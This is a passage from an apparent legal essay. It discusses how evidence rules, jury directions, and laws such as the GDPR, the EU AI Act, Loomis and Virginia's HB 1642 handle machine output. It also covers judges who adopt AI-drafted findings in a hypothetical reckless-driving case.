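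The U.S. Supreme Court read the rule narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Border officers had found more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in a car that Delilah Diaz was driving into California. She said the car belonged to her boyfriend and she knew nothing about the drugs. The prosecution had to prove that she did know. The trial judge would not let a federal agent testify that drug couriers always know what they are carrying, but allowed him to say that most do. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling six to three, reasoning that an opinion about most couriers is not an opinion about the defendant. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that a statement about how likely people like Diaz were to know was still an opinion about whether she knew.

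After *Diaz*, much depends on wording. The table shows how Rule 704(b) would probably apply to each of these outputs if an expert presented it in the collision case.

| Output | Does Rule 704(b) bar it? |
|---|---|
| The car was travelling at 68 mph | No, because speed is not a mental state |
| 97% of drivers in this situation notice the light | Probably not, because it describes drivers in general |
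| This driver noticed the light | Arguably not, because the element is awareness of a risk of death |
| This driver knew that he might kill someone | Yes |
| This was a gross deviation from law-abiding driving | Uncertain, because it evaluates conduct |
| Reckless driving detected | Depends on what the alert means |

If the alert means only that the car exceeded a set speed and braked late, it doesn't describe the driver's state of mind, although jurors could easily think it does. A judge could exclude the label under Rule 403, which lets courts exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. The prosecutor could still show the speed and braking data. If the alert instead means that the system inferred the driver was disregarding a known risk, an expert who repeated that conclusion would violate Rule 704(b).

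Rule 704(b) is less certain to apply if no expert repeats the dashboard's alert. The rule restricts an "expert witness". A dashboard is not a witness under the federal rules, and a police officer who photographed it would not be an expert. A judge could still exclude the alert under the rule's second sentence, which leaves questions about the defendant's mental state to the fact-finder alone. Amending the rules would be safer, and one added sentence could apply the same bar to machine output. Neither version of Rule 707 does this, because both adopt the reliability requirements of Rule 702 but leave out Rule 704(b).

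Even then, the bar would not match the line that Roth wants to draw. It most clearly protects the factual question of what the driver was aware of, and gives weaker protection to the evaluative question of whether his conduct was a gross deviation. It does not apply in civil cases, where an expert could give an opinion on mental state if the judge found it helpful. Judges can exclude opinions that merely tell jurors what verdict to reach, but they have more discretion about that than they have under Rule 704(b). *Diaz* weakens the protection further, because a company could change its system's output from "this driver knew" to "99.9% of such drivers know", and jurors could easily infer that this driver knew.

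The rewritten version does have one advantage, which is that a defence lawyer can investigate which drivers the company studied and how it found out what they knew. Judges who admit such a figure should insist on answers to both questions.

### Who should speak for the machine

Roth proposes that a human expert vouch for a machine's results, which would at least give the defence someone to question. But *Machine Testimony* also warns that an expert who merely reads out a result creates "a veneer of scrutiny" while the machine goes unexamined, so whether the expert helps depends on what they know.

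In the collision case, the officer who downloaded the recorder's data could confirm that it came from the defendant's car, but probably not that 68 mph was correct. An engineer who had tested that model of recorder could explain how often it is wrong and whether worn tyres or a skid would affect the figure. The technician who maintained the signal could say when someone last checked its clock. The defence needs the engineer if it disputes the speed and the technician if it disputes the light, so a rule that required a human sponsor without specifying who would be easy to satisfy and might achieve nothing.

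The redraft of Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to satisfy the judge, but not to appear before the jury. Roth pointed out at the May meeting that a written statement might be enough. Another version before the committee would have required a live expert at trial, giving jurors a better chance to hear about errors. That requirement would be wasteful in cases where nobody disputes the output. A reasonable compromise would let the defence demand a live witness who can answer a specific challenge, at the prosecution's expense.

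The constitutional right to confront witnesses already limits testimony by stand-ins for human analysts. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not convey an absent laboratory analyst's statements to the jury as the basis for his opinion. That rule protects the driver if a technician wrote a report about the signal but does not testify. It helps him much less against the signal's own log, as long as courts maintain that machines make no statements.

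### What to tell the jury

The committee's note to Rule 707 suggests that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable because a machine produced it. This is true, but it applies equally to a good log and a bad one. A more useful direction would identify the ways in which the particular machine might have failed and then tell jurors which questions its output leaves open. For the collision case, the judge could say:

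> According to the traffic signal's log, the light had been red for 3.2 seconds when the defendant's car passed it. You may accept or reject that record after considering whether anyone had checked the signal's clock and whether other evidence supports the log. Accepting that the light was red does not settle whether the defendant was reckless, because no machine in this case recorded what he knew or why he drove as he did. You may convict him of reckless homicide only if the prosecution has proved every element beyond a reasonable doubt: that he caused the death, that he knew his driving created a substantial risk of killing someone, that the risk was unjustifiable, and that ignoring it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have driven in his situation. You should consider all the evidence, including any reason he had for driving that way.

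The direction lets the jurors decide what colour the light was, so it does not go as far as Roth's tentative suggestion that the law could take that question from them. It uses the wording "may convict only if" rather than "must convict if", so it does not order jurors to convict someone they would rather spare.

Its middle paragraph addresses the danger that precise measurements will distract jurors from the driver's state of mind. Nobody knows whether that paragraph would work. Researchers could test it by giving mock jurors the same evidence with and without the paragraph, and checking whether it changes verdicts only when the evidence of awareness is weak. If it increased acquittals just as much when that evidence was strong, it would only be making jurors more lenient.

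### Separate questions in the verdict

A court could also make jurors answer the questions separately. American federal judges may ask for this in civil cases, but appeals courts discourage it in criminal ones. In 1969 a federal appeals court reversed the convictions of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock and others for conspiring to obstruct the military draft, partly because the trial judge had given the jury ten special questions. The court feared that such questions could lead jurors step by step to a guilty verdict they might not otherwise reach. In the collision case, if the form began with the light and the speed, jurors would give two easy answers against the driver before considering his reasons.

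In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that jurors need not give reasons, but found a Belgian murder trial unfair because the jury had answered only brief questions that did not show why it had convicted the defendant. More precise questions can help a convicted person understand the verdict and decide whether to appeal.

English judges often give jurors a written "route to verdict", a series of questions that leads to the right conclusion, but jurors announce only the verdict. This keeps the benefit of separating the issues without making jurors commit publicly to each answer. It also avoids the problem in the earlier example of three judges, where separate votes on each element convicted a driver whom the majority would have acquitted. English law allows majority verdicts if ten of twelve jurors agree. If two jurors doubted that the driver was aware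 of the risk and two others doubted that his driving was a gross deviation, each element would get the ten votes needed, although only eight jurors thought him guilty.

American courts could get some of the information without the pressure by taking a general verdict first and then, only if the jury convicts, asking a question such as whether all the jurors found that the light was red. If investigators later discovered that the signal's clock was wrong, a "yes" would give the driver a good argument for a new trial. A "no" would show that at least one juror had convicted him without accepting the log.

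## Laws that reserve the decision for a human

Evidence rules do not stop a judge from adopting whatever a program concludes. If a judge tried the collision case without a jury, a program could read the signal log, the recorder's data and the trial transcript and draft a finding that the driver was reckless, and the judge could simply sign it. Something similar has happened in less serious matters. In October 2025, two American federal judges told a senator that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft orders, which the judges had withdrawn because of errors.

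Lawmakers and courts have tried to keep humans making the decisions in four ways. They have barred courts from using certain machine judgments of a person, prohibited decisions based solely on automation, limited the weight given to machine advice, and required people to oversee the machine.

### France's ban on personality profiles in court

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The resulting alarm led to the Data Protection Act of 1978. Article 2 of the Act barred courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human conduct on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, it barred such processing only as the sole basis. A judge assessing conduct therefore could not rely on a computer profile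 at all, but an official could consider one along with other information.

Since 2019, the rule for courts has been in Article 47 of the same Act. A court decision that involves assessing a person's conduct may not be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Article 95 repeats the ban for criminal justice. French law now allows an algorithm to make some administrative decisions alone. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, accepted this change, but not for algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval.

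Of all the laws discussed here, the French ban comes closest to Roth's proposal, because it lets machines establish facts and restricts their role when a court assesses conduct. A breath test or a signal log doesn't evaluate anyone's personality, so a French judge may use either. But the ban applies only if the machine evaluated personality, which leaves a large gap. A program that worked only from the speed, the light and the driver's testimony could conclude that he was reckless without evaluating his personality. Its developer could argue that the ban did not apply, even though the program had made the moral judgment.

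If the program had instead used his old speeding tickets and private messages to classify him as a habitual risk-taker, the judge could not base her finding on that profile, however carefully she considered it. But she could still read the profile, be influenced by it, and give other reasons in her judgment. An appeal court would struggle to detect this.

The EU's AI Act contains a related ban, in force since February 2025, on systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts, so it would not stop a program from analysing the collision.

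### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The French Act influenced a 1995 European directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced in 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person may demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

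A separate Law Enforcement Directive covers the use of personal data by police, prosecutors and criminal courts. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision. Any such law must include safeguards, at minimum a right to obtain human intervention (quoted in Roth). Article 11 would therefore allow a country to authorise a program to find drivers reckless, if each driver could then ask for a person to step in. The right to a fair trial would probably be a greater obstacle to such a law.

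An organisation could try to evade these rules by adding a person who has no influence on the decision. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying machine-generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

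The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for more information about it. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because the bank had refused the loan. If that argument had succeeded, she would have had no way to find out how her score was calculated, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision and the bank could have said that it did not know the method.

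This reasoning suggests that the program's draft could count as the decision even though the judge signed it. However, *SCHUFA* interpreted the GDPR, not the Law Enforcement Directive, and the court did not specify how much reliance is "strong". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. A driver with one conviction could not show such a pattern. He would also have to raise the point on appeal, because neither the GDPR nor the directive lets data protection authorities supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

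Roth would adopt a similar rule for bail, prohibiting detention decisions based solely on a risk score. This rule would have the same weakness unless the law defined what the judge must do besides read the score.

### Advice that may not decide the case

American courts have tried to define this for sentencing. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the risk program discussed earlier, which rated him high risk on all three scales.

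The report warned that the scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor still relied on them. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, and the risk assessment tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

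The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS:

- A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- It may not be the determining factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The court justified the limits partly by quoting scholars who observe that the risk of future crime has no role in a sentence based on blameworthiness for a past crime. That reason applies even more strongly to a verdict, because a perfect prediction that the driver would reoffend would not make him any more reckless on the day of the collision.

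Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn judges in writing of five things: the company has kept secret how it weighs factors; the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals; some studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders; nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population when the court ruled; and its makers did not design it for sentencing. The court expected the list to change as researchers learned more.

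A note in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that the cautions would do little to make judges sceptical, partly because they do not indicate how serious the criticisms are. The facts of the case support this objection. The sentencing judge already had a warning not to use the scores to decide on prison, and he still listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. He may well have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and a judge defending his own sentence has a strong incentive to give that answer.

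Two members of the court wanted a stricter or clearer ruling. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though it is hard for anyone else to check which a judge has done. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," pointing out that the lawyers could answer few of its questions about how COMPAS works and that her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from the company that makes it.

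Virginia's legislature weakened a proposal much like Abrahamson's before passing it. The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent over-reliance on AI and keep human judgment central, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) required a qualified person to review each AI recommendation and document why they accepted, modified or rejected it. The version both chambers passed, *HB 1642* (2025), dropped the documentation requirement but barred any decision made "solely on the basis of" an AI tool's recommendation or prediction.

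Governor Youngkin then recommended changes, one of which replaced the ban on decisions made solely on the basis of AI with language about a human decision-maker. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) describes the new language as clarifying. The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) reports that the law took effect on 1 July 2025, and the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) still had the same text in June 2026. The law covers decisions from pretrial detention to parole, including adjudication. The judge or other responsible official must make the decision, and nobody may make one "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants may challenge an AI recommendation or prediction in any way the law already permits.

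The earlier version would have prohibited a judge from adopting a program's recommendation just because the program made it, since she would be deciding solely on that basis. Under the enacted version, she can defend the decision by saying that a human being was involved. A defendant's best answer would be that the law also requires the judge to make the decision, and that the judge only signed it.

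### A duty to oversee the machine

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as well as the people using them. It classifies AI as "high-risk" if courts are meant to use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to particular facts. This would include a program that drafts findings of recklessness. The category excludes tools for supporting tasks, such as anonymising judgments or handling communication between court staff. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides interpretation of the Act but does not itself create a duty.

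Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends a decision that a person will make. Under Article 26, the court or other body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

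These duties address causes of deference that a ban on "solely" automated decisions does not. Even a conscientious judge will find it hard to disagree with the draft if she cannot see which testimony the program used. But a system can enable oversight without ensuring that anyone exercises it. The developer could add a warning about automation bias and a "reject" button, the court could provide a half-day course, and the judge could still approve every draft. Experiments on reliance also give little reason to think that knowing about the bias is enough to prevent it.

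A general-purpose chatbot could also fall outside the rules at first, because a system's classification depends largely on its provider's intended use. If a judge pasted the trial transcript into a chatbot and asked for a finding, the provider could say that it never intended the product for courts. The Act partly addresses this by assigning the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The court could then have duties that it has no technical means of fulfilling.

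These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include tools for judges (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once they apply, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on such a system's output will generally have a right to an explanation of the system's role. That could help the driver find out that a program drafted the finding. The Act has no rule that makes a conviction invalid if the judge oversaw the program badly.

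### Whether a decision requires a mental process

All these laws assume that people can tell when a human has made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that even judges may disagree about this. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer discussed the request with both men, then entered information into a computer template, which generated a letter stating that the office agreed to accept payment of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge.

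Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. *‘It is a bad look’*, an article about the case, recounts that in May 2016 the office told him it had sent the letter in error and demanded about A$361,000 more in interest. Celantano testified that he had not read the letter before the system sent it and did not know how the sentence about interest had got there. He had not decided whether to cancel the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority.

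All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that A$839,115.43 would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled for the tax office. In their view, making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

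Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. In his view, an official who signed a mistyped letter without checking it would be bound by it, and he saw no reason to treat a letter produced from a computer template differently. He added that a court order is a decision even if it differs from what the judge intended.

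The majority's test helped the government escape a computer-generated promise in this case, even though it seems designed to safeguard human judgment. The test could do more harm in a criminal court. If a judge signed a machine-drafted acquittal without reading it, prosecutors might argue that nobody had acquitted the driver and that they could try him again. The majority might not extend the test to that situation, because they accepted that their description of a decision may not suit every legal issue.

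It would be better to ask separately whether a decision exists and whether it is lawful. A signed order should count as a decision, so that everyone can rely on it unless a court sets it aside. Its lawfulness should depend partly on whether the judge reached her own conclusion, and a person she convicted without doing so should be able to challenge the conviction on that ground. If the judge signed the order without reading it, the driver would keep an acquittal but could have a conviction overturned.

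Legislation can also specify whether a computer may make a decision. An Australian law on business names, for example, treats certain decisions by computer programs as an agency's own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian officials on drafting laws, warns that Senate committees will examine whether a bill would automate discretionary or evaluative decisions. The 2026 edition asks drafters to consider what happens when a person replaces a computer's decision with their own, including whether someone can appeal against the replacement. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that the government was still developing a general framework for automated decisions in July 2026.

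### A judge who signs the program's draft

The table shows how each law would probably treat the judge in two versions of the collision case. In the first, she signs the draft finding without reading it. In the second, the program has also profiled the driver's personality, and she studies the evidence, gives the profile some weight, and reaches her own conclusion. The table applies the *Loomis* limits by analogy because *Loomis* concerned sentencing.

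| Rule | She signs without reading | She decides for herself but gives a profile some weight |
|---|---|---|
| French ban | No breach unless the program evaluated his personality | Breach |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Probably a breach, unless national law authorises it | Probably no breach |
| *Loomis* limits | Breach, though the draft may supply the reasons she needs | No breach if other factors independently support the finding |
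| Virginia's law | Uncertain, because she was involved but may not have "made" the decision | No breach |
| AI Act, once it applies | Poor oversight, with no stated effect on the conviction | No breach if the developer and the court fulfil their duties |

The French ban produces almost the opposite results to the other laws, because it protects people from a kind of information rather than from an inattentive judge. A legal system would need two rules to protect people from both.

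The *Loomis* requirement that judges explain their independent reasons provided some check in 2016, because COMPAS produced scores and the judge had to write the explanation. A language model can now write that explanation, and could even produce the documentation described in Virginia's original bill, with a persuasive account of why the judge accepted the model's recommendation. Well-written reasons are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be that a judge has thought about the case.

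Courts have faced a similar problem with judges who copy from lawyers' drafts. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges for adopting the winning side's proposed findings word for word, but held that the findings are still the court's own. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a Canadian trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada presumed that he had done his job properly unless a party could show that a reasonable person would conclude he had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently. The copying alone was not enough to show this, partly because he had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments.

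That presumption is harder to justify for a machine's draft. The opposing lawyer in *Cojocaru* had seen the submissions and could challenge them before the judge decided, but a driver may never learn that a program drafted the finding against him. He also cannot simply ask the judge how she decided. In a dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1936 that "the one who decides must hear". But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the court disapproved of questioning the responsible official about his mental processes, comparing him to a judge, whom nobody may question that way.

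Evidence of real consideration must therefore come from records that exist without such questioning. The most convincing records would predate the draft. If the judge wrote a short note of her provisional view after the trial, before opening the program's finding, an appeal court could see what she thought without the program's help. Her questions at the hearing would also count. If she asked the driver why he did not brake for the crossing, and whether he had considered calling an ambulance, she was clearly working on the question of justification.

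Changes to the draft can help show that she used her own judgment. Correcting the spelling of a street name shows only that she read that line. It is much stronger evidence if she noticed that the program had ignored testimony about the dying child and explained how that testimony affected her conclusion. Agreeing with the draft is not suspicious in itself, since many findings of recklessness are easy.

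Access records are useful mainly for detecting when a judge has not read a full draft. A 2,000-word draft takes eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a judge who opened it at 4:02 and signed at 4:05 almost certainly did not read it all. If she signed an hour after opening it, she may have read it closely or spent the time on something else.

Courts could also test how judges use the program in general. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. A court could similarly give judges mock case files in which some drafts contain serious mistakes. If a judge approved nine out of ten faulty drafts, her signature on a real one would be weak evidence that she had checked it. The files would have to be fictional, because no defendant should face a deliberately false finding. Outside researchers could compare how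 often judges depart from real drafts, but not in every country. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or compare their professional practices. This protects judges from profiling but also makes it harder to identify those who approve every draft.

A workable rule would require the court to tell both sides that it used a program, and to keep the original draft, the access record and any earlier note by the judge. Confidential notes could go to the appeal court alone. If these records do not show that the judge considered whether the driver was reckless, the appeal court should send the case to a different judge. Asking the first judge whether she would have reached the same conclusion without the program would repeat the mistake in *Loomis*.
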